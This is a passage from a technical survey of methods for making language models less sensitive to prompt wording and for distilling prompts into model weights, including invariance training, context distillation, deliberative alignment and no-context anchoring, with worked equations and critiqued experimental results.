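$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{altered}} + \lambda_3\, \mathrm{JS}(p, p')$$

The first two are the ordinary losses for producing the right output from each version. In the third, $p$ and $p'$ are the model's probabilities for an output token given the original and the altered request, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

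$$\mathrm{JS}(p,p') = \tfrac12\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac12\sum_k p'_k \ln\frac{p'_k}{m_k}, \qquad m_k = \tfrac12(p_k + p'_k)$$

Suppose only two intents are possible, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 for the original request and 0.6 for the altered one. The divergence is 0.063. It would be zero if both probabilities were 0.6, or if both were 0.1. The term rewards agreement even on a wrong answer, so the other two terms have to keep the model accurate.

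On one dataset, replacing words with synonyms lowered the intent accuracy of a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B from 89.2% to 76.8%. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each version of the training recovered, averaged over the three kinds of alteration.

| Added to training on the original requests | Intents | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement term only | 9% | 15% |
| Loss on altered requests only | 46% | 49% |
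| Both (PPCL) | 59% | 69% |
| Loss on altered requests only, with about ten times as many of them | 58% | 59% |

Most of the recovery came from ordinary training on altered requests. The agreement term was weak on its own, but combined with this training it helped, mainly by letting Qiang and colleagues get similar or better results with far fewer altered requests. As with PAFT, the tests used the same task and kinds of alteration as the training.

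### Pulling hidden states together

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, acted on the model's hidden states instead of its outputs. Their method, CoIN, compares three kinds of item. The anchor is an ordinary training example, with hidden state $h$ at its last token. The positive has the same question and answer but a differently worded instruction, with hidden state $h^+$. The negatives have the anchor's instruction but different questions and answers, with hidden states $h^-_j$. The contrastive loss is

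$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h,\,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h,\,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\cos(h,\,h^-_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is 0.05. With one negative, the loss is 0.69 if the anchor is equally similar to the positive and the negative. If the cosines are 0.8 and 0.7, it falls to 0.13. The model therefore lowers the loss by making a reworded version of the same question look more like the anchor than a different question does. Yan and colleagues add this to the ordinary loss and scale it to about the same size, because too much weight on it damaged the model's answers.

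The experiments compared training Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, with CoIN and training it on the same data without the contrastive term. CoIN raised average accuracy from 63.1% to 67.5% when some words in the test instructions were replaced, and from 67.9% to 69.4% when the instructions were paraphrased. Oddly, the gain was smaller for paraphrases than for any other kind of change, although training used only paraphrases.

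### Conflicting gradients

All these methods change the model's inputs or the loss, but they combine updates in the standard way. Training computes a gradient for each parameter, which measures how the loss changes as that parameter changes, and averages it over the examples in a batch. Two wordings of a question can produce gradients with opposite signs for the same parameter, which partly cancel when averaged.

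Sadrieh measured this in Llama 3.2 1B by calculating a separate gradient $g_l$ for each of $T$ templates. At least two templates disagreed about the direction for 57% of the parameters. The share of the gradient's magnitude lost in averaging was

$$1 - \frac{\left\| \frac{1}{T}\sum_l g_l \right\|}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_l \|g_l\|} \approx 0.20$$

The 57% figure makes the conflict look larger than it is, because a parameter counts as conflicting even if only one template pushes it in the opposite direction from the rest. If five templates pushed in random directions, about 94% of parameters would show a conflict. The gradients as a whole pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. Different questions in the same wording also push parameters in different directions, so the 57% would be easier to interpret alongside the equivalent figure for those questions.

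Conflict was greatest in the early layers and declined with depth. Sadrieh suggests that the later layers depend less on the surface form of the prompt.

To reduce the cancellation, Sadrieh adapted two methods that researchers had developed for merging separately trained models. Suppose three wordings give one parameter gradients of 3, 2 and −1. The plain average is 1.33. Prompt-TIES combines them in three steps:

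1. In each wording's gradient, set the smallest fifth of the entries to zero. Suppose all three values here survive.
2. Add up the values and take the sign of the total. The total is 4, so the sign is positive.
3. Average only the values with that sign, which gives (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5.

The vote in the second step weights each gradient by its size, so gradients of 5, −1 and −1 would also give a positive sign. Prompt-DARE changes only the first step. It drops a random fifth of the entries and multiplies the rest by 1.25, which keeps each entry's expected value the same. If it dropped the 2, the remaining values would be 3.75 and −1.25, and the result would be 3.75.

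### A comparison on unfamiliar tasks

Sadrieh then compared all these approaches, except noisy instructions, on tasks absent from training. The 48 training datasets covered tasks such as summarization and sentiment classification, while the 11 test datasets covered other kinds of tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. People wrote all the templates. Sadrieh fully fine-tuned the two small models and trained adapters for the two larger ones.

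The main score, Rouge-L, measures the longest sequence of words that the model's answer shares with the reference answer. To measure sensitivity, Sadrieh calculated the variance of each example's score across templates, then averaged it over the examples that the model solved with at least one template. Without that restriction, a model could look stable by failing every time. Each cell below gives the average score out of 100, followed by the variance, which is calculated from scores on a 0 to 1 scale.

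| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template (average of three runs) | 48.2 (0.128) | 51.7 (0.136) | 63.4 (0.036) | 53.6 (0.032) |
| Many templates, shuffled | 52.2 (0.114) | 54.8 (0.124) | 65.8 (0.031) | 59.9 (0.033) |
| Many templates, one at a time | 54.0 (0.115) | 53.9 (0.124) | 64.9 (0.029) | 58.0 (0.033) |
| PPCL | 52.1 (0.124) | 51.1 (0.143) | 65.5 (0.022) | 56.9 (0.036) |
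| CoIN | 51.0 (0.119) | 54.5 (0.130) | 64.3 (0.035) | 59.4 (0.030) |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 (0.067) | 54.1 (0.056) | 64.3 (0.026) | 55.0 (0.034) |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 (0.063) | 54.0 (0.056) | 63.7 (0.029) | 54.6 (0.033) |

Training on varied wordings improved accuracy the most. Shuffling all the templates together gave the best score on three of the four models, and using one template at a time, as PAFT does, was best on the fourth. These runs took several times as many training steps as the single-template runs, but Sadrieh found no benefit from longer training in preliminary tests, so the extra steps are probably not the main reason for the improvement.

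Training on varied wordings improved stability much less on new tasks. For Qwen3 0.6B, going from one template per dataset to all of them cut the variance from 0.070 to 0.033 on the training tasks, but only from 0.133 to 0.119 on new ones. This suggests a limit to PAFT's impressive result, since practice with many wordings of a task makes a model steadier on that task but apparently teaches it little about handling reworded instructions in general.

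Gradient merging, by contrast, reduced variance but barely changed the average score. Compared with plain averaging on the same kind of batches, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance from 0.119 to 0.067 in the small Llama model and from 0.111 to 0.056 in the small Qwen model. Training on shuffled templates still gave higher average scores, by 2.2 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen.

The benefit of merging depends on the scoring, however. Under the main measure, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance relative to shuffled templates by 41% in the Llama model and 55% in the Qwen model, but the reductions were 21% and 40% when the average included only examples that the model answered perfectly at least once. Partial marks can lower the variance without making answers more consistent. An example that scores 1 under half the templates and 0 under the rest has a variance of 0.25, while one that scores 0.6 instead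 of 1 has a variance of 0.09.

When Sadrieh instead had the models choose the most probable of the listed answers, the reduction shrank to 8% and 2%. Sadrieh argues that this scoring can hide sensitivity in the text a model writes, which is what a user sees. That is a good reason to prefer the main measure, but merging seems to have had little effect on how consistently the models favoured the right option.

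Merging also left a large gap between good and bad templates. In Llama 3.2 1B, the best template's average score was 29 points above the worst one's with Prompt-TIES, compared with 20 points with CoIN. A method can stabilize individual answers without narrowing this gap, because on average, as noted earlier, 54% of the variability per example comes from the combination of template and example. Sadrieh calculated that share as

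$$1 - \frac{\text{gap between the best and worst template's average score}}{\text{average gap between the best and worst score on each example}}$$

In the earlier example of ten questions with four flipped answers, the two gaps are 0 and 0.4, so the combination accounts for all of the variability. In Sadrieh's tests, it accounted for only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on almost every question. HellaSwag was also the only dataset where merging did not give the lowest variance.

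Sadrieh picked the six cause-and-effect questions on which the Llama model trained with shuffled templates was least stable. The Prompt-TIES model answered four of them the same way under all seven templates. Three of those answers were right, but on the fourth question the model wrongly predicted that a couple who had just got engaged would "take some time apart". Almost any second model would probably have looked steadier on these questions, because Sadrieh chose them for the first model's instability.

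### Adapters and Qwen3 8B

Merging lost its advantage on the two larger models. PPCL had the lowest variance on Llama 3.1 8B, and one of the single-template runs narrowly beat every other method on Qwen3 8B.

Sadrieh attributes this to the adapters, citing research in which separately trained adapters stored their changes in incompatible ways. That explanation fits less well here, since the gradients for all the wordings are computed for the same adapter's parameters. Model size is another possible cause. The larger models had much less variance to remove, and neither received full fine-tuning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of using adapters.

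Sadrieh also advises caution about Qwen3 8B in general. Its best score was only about five points above that of the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Qwen3 8B's adapter did not cover the output layer, whereas Llama 3.1 8B's did, and this omission may have prevented Qwen3 8B from adapting properly to the training templates.

### Why agreement did not transfer

PPCL and CoIN had both worked in their original tests, so Sadrieh checked whether each method had changed what it was designed to change. PPCL had, but mainly on the tasks used in training. In Llama 3.2 1B, the divergence between answers to different wordings was 0.024 on those tasks with PPCL, compared with 0.032 with shuffled templates. On new tasks, it was 0.088 with PPCL, slightly worse than the 0.084 with shuffled templates. In the Qwen models, PPCL did not produce the lowest divergence even on the training tasks.

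CoIN's problem appears to be that it takes the hidden state from the last token of the whole example, which comes after the answer. The positive always has the same answer as the anchor, and the negatives have different ones, so the model can lower the loss by encoding the answer already in its input, without representing the anchor's and the positive's instructions alike.

Sadrieh's measurements fit this explanation. They compare the cosine similarity of hidden states for two wordings of one question with the similarity for two different questions. After the answer, the difference was 0.78 for CoIN in Llama 3.2 1B and less than 0.02 for every other method. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to start answering, it was 0.21 for CoIN and 0.24 for shuffled templates.

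Moving the contrastive loss to the end of the prompt raised the difference there to 0.61 in both small models, but their answers did not become more stable. The average score fell by 0.4 points in the Llama model and 4.4 in the Qwen model. Bringing equivalent prompts closer together was evidently not enough to make the models answer them alike. This casts doubt on Liu and Chu's view that prompt sensitivity arises because a model keeps equivalent prompts apart internally. It isn't a direct refutation, because Sadrieh measured angles relative to other questions, while Liu and Chu measured distances.

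The comparison doesn't show that PPCL and CoIN fail at their original purpose, since a company that trains a voice assistant for a fixed set of commands doesn't need transfer to new tasks. Sadrieh tuned the weight of PPCL's agreement term on only one model, so better settings might have improved its results on the other models.

### When a difference in wording matters

Training for invariance needs reliable information about which differences to ignore, and the training data often supply it imperfectly.

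Qiang and colleagues present one doubtful case as a success. Their paraphrasing software turned "create an alarm for today at ten am" into "set a reminder for today at ten am". Before training with PPCL, the model treated the second request as a calendar entry, which many users would consider correct, but afterward it set an alarm. The pair had passed an automatic similarity check, but two requests can score as highly similar and still call for different actions.

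Noisy instructions carry a greater risk of this kind. In an example from Alajrami and colleagues, random replacement turned "Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter, easier to understand form" into "Rewrite the previous paragraph in a new, easier to understand it". The desired response stayed the same, so this example trained the model to shorten a text when the instruction no longer asked for it. In a test question that began "Which sentence has the correct adjective order", the same process changed "correct" to "following", but no order was given. The altered question has no right answer, yet Alajrami and colleagues count the model's answer as an error.

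CoIN's negatives all keep the instruction and change the question, so a model that ignored the instruction completely could have a very low contrastive loss. The ordinary loss discourages this, but only where the input doesn't already reveal the task. Better negatives would keep the question and change the meaning of the instruction, by pairing "Does this passage answer the query?" with "Does this passage fail to answer the query?" for the same passage, with opposite answers.

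*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guard models, which judge whether another model's response is safe, to give consistent scores to paraphrases of a response. It uses an LLM judge to remove from the training data any paraphrase that changes the meaning. This filtering helps, but it doesn't teach the model to notice a small change in wording that alters the meaning.

The main tests of PAFT, PPCL, CoIN and gradient merging all use rewordings that are supposed to leave the answer the same, so they could miss a loss of sensitivity to meaning. Some models already miss small changes in meaning. Schröder and colleagues found that models barely changed their moral ratings when one altered word reversed the sense of a scenario. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) collected 11,853 responses from six frontier models and reports that fewer than half of the models adapted when a single swap, such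 as a reversed condition or a different unit, changed the task. It concludes that tests of sensitivity must include short edits that change the meaning. The models in these studies had not necessarily been trained for invariance, but such training could make the weakness worse.

A model can give stable scores across paraphrases and still respond to changes in meaning. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that match images with captions, checking whether a model's score stayed the same when a caption was paraphrased and fell when an edit made the caption false. Models in the CLIP family did well on both tests. The SigLIP models' scores varied more under paraphrase, and these models scored the true caption above the false one only about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

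## Training a prompt's effect into the weights

All the training methods described so far leave the instructions in the prompt and are meant to make their wording matter less. Context distillation instead trains a model to behave without the instructions as it would have behaved with them, so they can be removed. If this works, the prompt's effect has been internalised, meaning it comes from the weights. The developer's wording can then no longer vary between requests, although the user's still can.

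### Training on a prompt's text or on its effect

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. To get a helpful assistant from a model that only continued text, they gave it a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. This worked, but the prompt filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens the model could read at once, and the model had to process it again for every conversation.

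Fine-tuning a model on a prompt's text has a different effect from giving it the prompt. Suppose the prompt $C$ is the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model that reads this list will continue with 64. A model fine-tuned on the list becomes more likely to write such lists, but the training does not teach it to begin a new text with 64. Prompting gives $P(X \mid C)$, the probability of a text $X$ after the prompt. Fine-tuning changes $P(X)$, the probability of $X$ on its own, to make texts like $C$ more likely.

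Context distillation trains on the prompt's effect instead:

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big) = \sum_X p_0(X \mid C)\,\log\frac{p_0(X \mid C)}{p_\theta(X)}$$

Here the teacher, $p_0$, is the original model, which receives the prompt. The student, $p_\theta$, starts as a copy of the teacher but doesn't receive the prompt. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the teacher and student give every text the same probability, and grows as the student gives less probability to texts that are likely under the teacher. Askell and colleagues estimated it on text from a large corpus, since no one can sum over all possible texts.

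The distilled model produced about as little toxic text as the prompted one. But in direct comparisons, people preferred the prompted model's replies about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues consider weak evidence that distillation lost something. Distillation's advantage over fine-tuning on the prompt's text was much smaller when they gave both resulting models a short prompt.

### Internalising instructions, examples and facts

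*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to detailed task instructions. The teacher sees an input in a template with a task description and solved examples, while the student sees it in a shorter template or on its own. The teacher may also reason step by step before answering. The student then trains on the final answer without the reasoning, so it learns to answer directly.

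On ten tasks, an 11-billion-parameter model scored 9.0 out of 100 without instructions, since the input alone didn't specify the task. It scored 43.4 with instructions, and 34.7 without them after distillation. Distillation therefore recovered about three quarters of the instructions' benefit, and the distilled model processed one eleventh as many tokens.

Another of their experiments shows how a student can appear to have learned an instruction when it has learned something simpler. They assigned a number to each of four classification tasks and trained the student to perform the task matching the number it saw. They then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. They also tested the student with the wrong number, because a student that uses the number should then fail at the original task.

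| Training inputs | Accuracy with the right number | Accuracy with the wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Each number appears only with its own task's inputs | 68% | 61% |
| Each number appears with inputs from all four tasks | 70% | 16% |

When each task had its own inputs, the student mostly recognised the task from the kind of text it received and ignored the number. Testing with only the right numbers would not have revealed this. Mixing the inputs largely fixed the problem. Choi's paraphrase tests left open the same possibility, that a model learns to perform a task whenever the input looks familiar.

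In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) used a prompted model to answer questions from an existing dataset. They then trained a low-rank adapter to give each token of those answers the same probability without the prompt as the model gave it with the prompt. This can take as little as five minutes. On six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and common sense, the adapted model's accuracy without examples in its prompt was within 1.4% of the original model's accuracy with them.

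Stopping the training early gives a weaker version of the prompt's effect. Bhargava and colleagues report that a model partly trained on an instruction to always be sad produced moderately sad text, rather than alternating between neutral and very sad answers.

They also internalised two news reports about the arrest and release of Telegram's founder. Accuracy on 20 questions about them rose from 5% to 77.5%, compared with 80% when the reports were in the prompt. In another example, the model had internalised a headline about a typhoon in Japan. When a user there asked whether to go out without an umbrella, the model advised against it. The question doesn't mention a typhoon, so the model had learned more than a fixed reply. But a few chosen examples don't measure how consistently it would answer the same question in different words.

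A model trained to internalise a prompt doesn't always match the prompted model. In *Generative Prompt Internalization*, Shin, Ji and colleagues (2024) tried to internalise prompts of 474 to 1,424 tokens that told Llama-3-8B-Instruct how to run computer commands, browse the web and shop online. When they trained all the weights on 1,000 examples with KL divergence as the only loss, the model scored zero on all three tasks. They suspect that 1,000 examples were too few.

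Their own method trains an adapter to reproduce the teacher's answers, write out the missing prompt, and explain why that prompt calls for a different answer. This kept 82% of the prompted model's performance on the two web tasks and 100% on computer commands. The prompted model had succeeded at only 25 of the 144 command tasks, which makes the 100% less impressive.

### Training with a policy and then removing it

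OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applies a related method to safety rules. OpenAI used it for o1, an early reasoning model, in four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the written safety policy in the system prompt (instructions from the developer that come before the conversation). The model then reasons about the policy and answers a user's request.
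3. Delete the policy from these examples and fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can see the policy scores the answers.

Step 3 is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the text the model wrote, so unlike Askell's loss, it doesn't match the teacher's whole probability distribution. It also keeps the reasoning, which Snell and colleagues removed. Given a new request, the model can therefore recall the relevant rules and write them into its reasoning before it answers. This way, parts of the policy can still be in the model's context even though the policy is no longer in the prompt.

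OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and models from two other companies at refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, and that the training generalised well to unfamiliar safety scenarios. In one example, a user hid a request for untraceable payments in a simple letter-substitution code. The model decoded it, considered the policy and refused.

The code changes the form of the request but not its meaning, so this is one case of a model still following an internalised rule after a large change in wording. But OpenAI chose the example. Because o1 also differed from GPT-4o in its reasoning and reinforcement learning, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from training with the policy and removing it.

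Later work has applied the method more widely. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* uses context distillation to train safety guidelines into a model, and reports that the model generalises better to unfamiliar requests. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses a stronger reasoning model to write training examples for a weaker one. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues say that the method's effect on open models, which often reason less well, is understudied.

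### Learning from the student's own answers

A student trained only on the teacher's text sees no examples of how to continue from its own mistakes. In use, if it generates one unusual token, the text that follows can become unlike anything in its training.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, address this by having the student write the training text. The student answers a question $x$ without the prompt $c$. The teacher then reads the prompt, the question and the student's answer $y$, and gives its own probabilities for each token. Training adjusts the student to reduce

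$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s_t\,\|\,r_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the student's probability distribution for token $t$ of the answer, $r_t$ is the teacher's, and $\mathbb{E}_y$ is the average over answers that the student writes.

This loss uses the student's text and the reverse KL divergence, which puts the student first, while Askell's loss uses the forward divergence, which puts the teacher first.

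Suppose only two tokens are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives each 0.5. The two divergences are

$$\text{forward: } 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.37$$

$$\text{reverse: } 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.51$$

Another student might assign a probability of 0.999 to the teacher's more likely token and 0.001 to the other. The forward divergence is still 0.37, because this student almost never produces a token that the teacher produces a tenth of the time. The reverse divergence falls to 0.10, because the student rarely produces tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

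Both divergences are zero for a perfect copy, so the choice matters when the student can't copy the teacher exactly. The forward divergence pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, even if that means giving too much probability to poor answers. The reverse divergence lets the student concentrate on the teacher's most likely answers and drop the rest.

Ye and colleagues distilled system prompts for medical questions and for detecting harmful content. The table gives accuracy on 500 test questions for each task. "Ordinary distillation" uses the teacher's text and the forward divergence.

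| Task and model | Original | With the prompt | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
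| Safety, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

On-policy distillation did better in five of the six cases, though some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The comparison changes both the source of the text and the direction of the divergence, so it can't show which change helped.

Every distilled model was more accurate than its teacher. A perfect copy would have matched the teacher's accuracy, so these students must have learned something else as well. Ye and colleagues found similar gains in mathematics and text-based games, and point out that the student had been trained on problems the original model never saw. They also saved a checkpoint every two steps in those experiments and reported the one with the highest test accuracy. With only 128 test games, a win rate of around 35% has a standard error of about four points, so picking the best of 25 checkpoints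 could add several points by itself.

On-policy training did less damage to other abilities. Before distillation, Qwen3-1.7B scored 67.3% on a separate test of following instructions. After distillation of tips for Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, it scored 67.1% with on-policy training and 65.1% with ordinary distillation.

The drawback is that the student has to generate new answers throughout training. Fifty steps with 128 answers each require 6,400 answers, each up to 16,384 tokens long in the mathematics experiments. The teacher has to process all of them with the prompt attached. The teacher's weights also need to stay fixed. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, accuracy was 53.9% with a fixed teacher and 18.8% when the teacher changed along with the student.

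### Producing an adapter without a new training run

All these methods need a separate training run for each prompt. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a second network once, on about 3.2 million texts. This network converts a new document into a low-rank adapter for the language model in less than a second. Ordinary distillation took 40 seconds to several minutes per document.

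On questions about short passages, a 2-billion-parameter model with such an adapter reached 82.5% of its score when it could read the passage. But the adapter could lower the score when the question was unrelated to the internalised text. After internalising only the sentence "You are a useful assistant", the model scored 0.096 on the same kind of question, less than half of the original model's 0.201. Ordinary distillation of that sentence did not lower the score (0.211). Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the cause is their network's training data, in which every question was about the internalised text.

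### Giving the original prompt back

If a model has fully internalised a prompt, adding the prompt back should make no difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Returns* that adding it back often makes the model worse. They used on-policy distillation to train prompts into models, covering 14 combinations of task and model, and tested each trained model (the student) with and without the original prompt. Their main measure, harm, is the percentage of the questions a student answers correctly without the prompt that it gets wrong when the prompt is included.

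Llama 3.2 3B shows the problem most clearly on medical questions. Before distillation, the prompt raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. After distillation, the prompt lowered it from 74.8% to 65.3%. Out of 500 questions, adding the prompt back changed about 59 right answers to wrong ones and about 11 wrong answers to right ones.

Wang and colleagues sort the 14 combinations into three groups. In eight combinations, adding the prompt back substantially lowered accuracy. In some of the others, the prompt still helped, which suggests that the student hadn't fully internalised it. In the rest, it made little difference.

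They attribute the harm to the loss, which only compares the student without the prompt to the teacher with it. The weight updates also change how the student behaves with the prompt, but nothing in training controls that behavior.

Some of the measured harm is probably chance. In the games and the mathematics problems, the software sampled the student's answers at random. A model with a 60% chance of solving each problem would, on average, fail 40% of the problems it had solved if it tried them again with the same prompt. Qwen3 1.7B had a harm rate of 15.9% in mathematics, but its accuracy was almost the same with the prompt (61.6%) as without it (61.7%), which looks more like random variation than an effect of the prompt. A second run without the prompt would have measured the noise floor, as in the study of LLM judges by Bellibatlu and colleagues. The medical and safety tests always used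 the most probable token, so their results are better evidence. All eight combinations in those tests showed some harm, from 3.7% to 15.7%.

Bhargava and colleagues had found the opposite. Their adapted models were often more accurate when given the original prompt again. On GSM8K, this brought Llama 3 to 81.0%, above the 79.6% that Meta had published. Charakorn and colleagues also saw slight gains on two of their document benchmarks when the model reread a text it had internalised.

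Putting the prompt back after training may push the model further in the direction that training already moved it, which would reconcile these findings. This would help if training hadn't moved the model far enough, and hurt if the prompt then made it overshoot. Bhargava and colleagues describe the effect as amplifying the prompt. But the studies also used different prompts, models and training methods, any of which could explain the different results. Even when putting the prompt back raises the average score, it can break some answers while fixing more.

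### Training the model to tolerate the prompt

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, No-Context Anchoring, adds a term that penalises the student for answering differently when the prompt is present:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)]\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, and the weight $\beta$ was usually 0.5. The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds the student's answer without the prompt fixed as a target, so training adjusts only its answer with the prompt. This term resembles the agreement term in PPCL, but it compares answers with and without a prompt rather than answers to two wordings of a request. It requires one extra pass through the network per training step.

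The table shows six of the 14 combinations. Each cell gives accuracy (or win rate) without the prompt, then with it, then harm, all in percent.

| Task and student | On-policy distillation | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.8 / 65.3 / 15.7 | 74.7 / 75.3 / 1.6 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 / 63.8 / 11.8 | 62.5 / 61.8 / 7.6 |
| Safety, Qwen3 8B | 78.5 / 78.2 / 5.5 | 79.2 / 78.9 / 3.3 |
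| Sokoban, Qwen3 1.7B | 51.0 / 32.8 / 35.7 | 52.6 / 53.6 / 2.4 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3 1.7B | 73.4 / 86.5 / 5.6 | 74.5 / 70.1 / 13.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B | 61.7 / 61.6 / 15.9 | 62.0 / 62.0 / 14.3 |

Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. The share of questions that students answered correctly both with and without the prompt rose by 5.3 points. Wang and colleagues trained each student only once, so small differences, such as those in mathematics, could be due to chance, but the drop from 15.7% to 1.6% is too large to dismiss.

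When the student was trained to match the teacher both with and without the prompt, accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66% early in training, then slowly recovered. This seems a more natural solution, and a perfect match would make the two answers identical. But a student can match the teacher fairly closely in both cases and still give two different answers, for example when the teacher assigns them similar probabilities.

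Wang and colleagues also derive a guarantee. If $A$ is any outcome, such as a correct answer, returning the prompt can change its probability by at most

$$\big|\pi_\theta(A \mid x, c) - \pi_\theta(A \mid x)\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)}$$

A divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 10 percentage points. But this is the divergence for the whole response, summed over its tokens. If a response has 100 tokens and each contributes 0.02, the total is 2 and the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. For long answers, the measured reduction in harm is much better evidence than the guarantee.

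On Frozen Lake, the smaller student still benefited greatly from the prompt after ordinary on-policy distillation, winning 86.5% of games with it. Anchoring lowered this to 70.1%, because it trained the student to act as if the prompt weren't there. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting the anchor to how much of the prompt's effect the student has internalised.

This is the same risk as with the invariance training described earlier, since a model can become consistent by ignoring information it should use. Suppose a company trains its safety policy into a model's weights and later puts a revised version in the prompt. The model should follow the revision, but anchoring has rewarded it for giving the same answer whether or not the old policy is in the prompt. To rule this out, one would have to give the model an edited prompt that calls for a different answer and check that the answer changes.

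### Internalisation compared with invariance

A distilled model can match the prompted model but fail to carry the behaviour over to unfamiliar requests. Even if the behaviour does carry over, the model can still be sensitive to wording.

Many experiments have found that the adapted model matches the prompted one, though rarely completely. Most of them compare accuracy, but two models with the same accuracy can answer different questions correctly. Bhargava and colleagues made a stricter comparison for their "always sad" prompt, using the log probabilities that each model gave to whole responses. On questions absent from training, the adapted model's log probabilities closely followed the prompted model's ($r^2$ of at least 0.96).

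There is less evidence about unfamiliar requests, though OpenAI and *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* both report that internalised safety rules carried over to them. The instruction-following test that Ye and colleagues used measures whether the student kept its other abilities, not whether it applies the internalised prompt in new situations.

The behaviour also must not affect unrelated requests. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, stored each document in its own adapter and then asked general common-sense questions. Switching on an adapter lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 85.2% to 72.4%. Their method switches the adapter off when uncertainty about the first token is high, which suggests that the question isn't about the document. In the 0.5-billion-parameter version, this raised accuracy from 37.3% to 45.6%, close to the original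 47.8%.

None of these results shows that distillation makes a model less sensitive to how users word their requests, and the loss gives little reason to expect it. If the student matches the teacher perfectly, then for any two wordings $x$ and $x'$ of a request,

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x') = \log p_0(y \mid c, x) - \log p_0(y \mid c, x')$$

The student copies the teacher's sensitivity. If the prompted model calls a comment harmful with probability 0.8 in one wording and 0.4 in another, a student that matches it perfectly does too. Distillation could still help indirectly. Pecher and colleagues found that clear instructions make a model much steadier, and a student trained to reproduce the effect of such instructions might stay steadier without them in the prompt.

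The wording of the internalised prompt still matters, since it determines what the student learns. Ye and colleagues distilled three randomly chosen sets of tips for Frozen Lake. The win rate was 20.2 ± 2.2% with the tips in the prompt and 26.5 ± 6.4% after on-policy distillation. The sets differed in content as well as wording, and three are too few for a firm conclusion, but distillation didn't make the choice of prompt irrelevant.

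Askell and colleagues came closest to testing paraphrases of user requests. They wrote several versions of many evaluation questions, mostly paraphrases, but dropped them because the differences rarely confused large models. This is evidence about large models in general, not about whether distillation changes their sensitivity. They also found that the layout of one test, which asks for the last word of a passage, affected accuracy much more than their prompt did. Adding the prompt did not reduce the difference in accuracy between layouts, so a student that copied the prompted model faithfully would have the same weakness.

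Charakorn and colleagues varied the instructions around their training questions, which might have made their adapters more robust to wording. But they tested the adapters with a single template on all but one benchmark, so their results can't show whether the variation helped.

A direct test would give several paraphrases of each request to the original model, the prompted model and the distilled model, and repeat each one to measure chance variation. A small change to the loss could also train for invariance, by showing the teacher one wording and the student another:

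$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(y \mid c, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x')\big)$$

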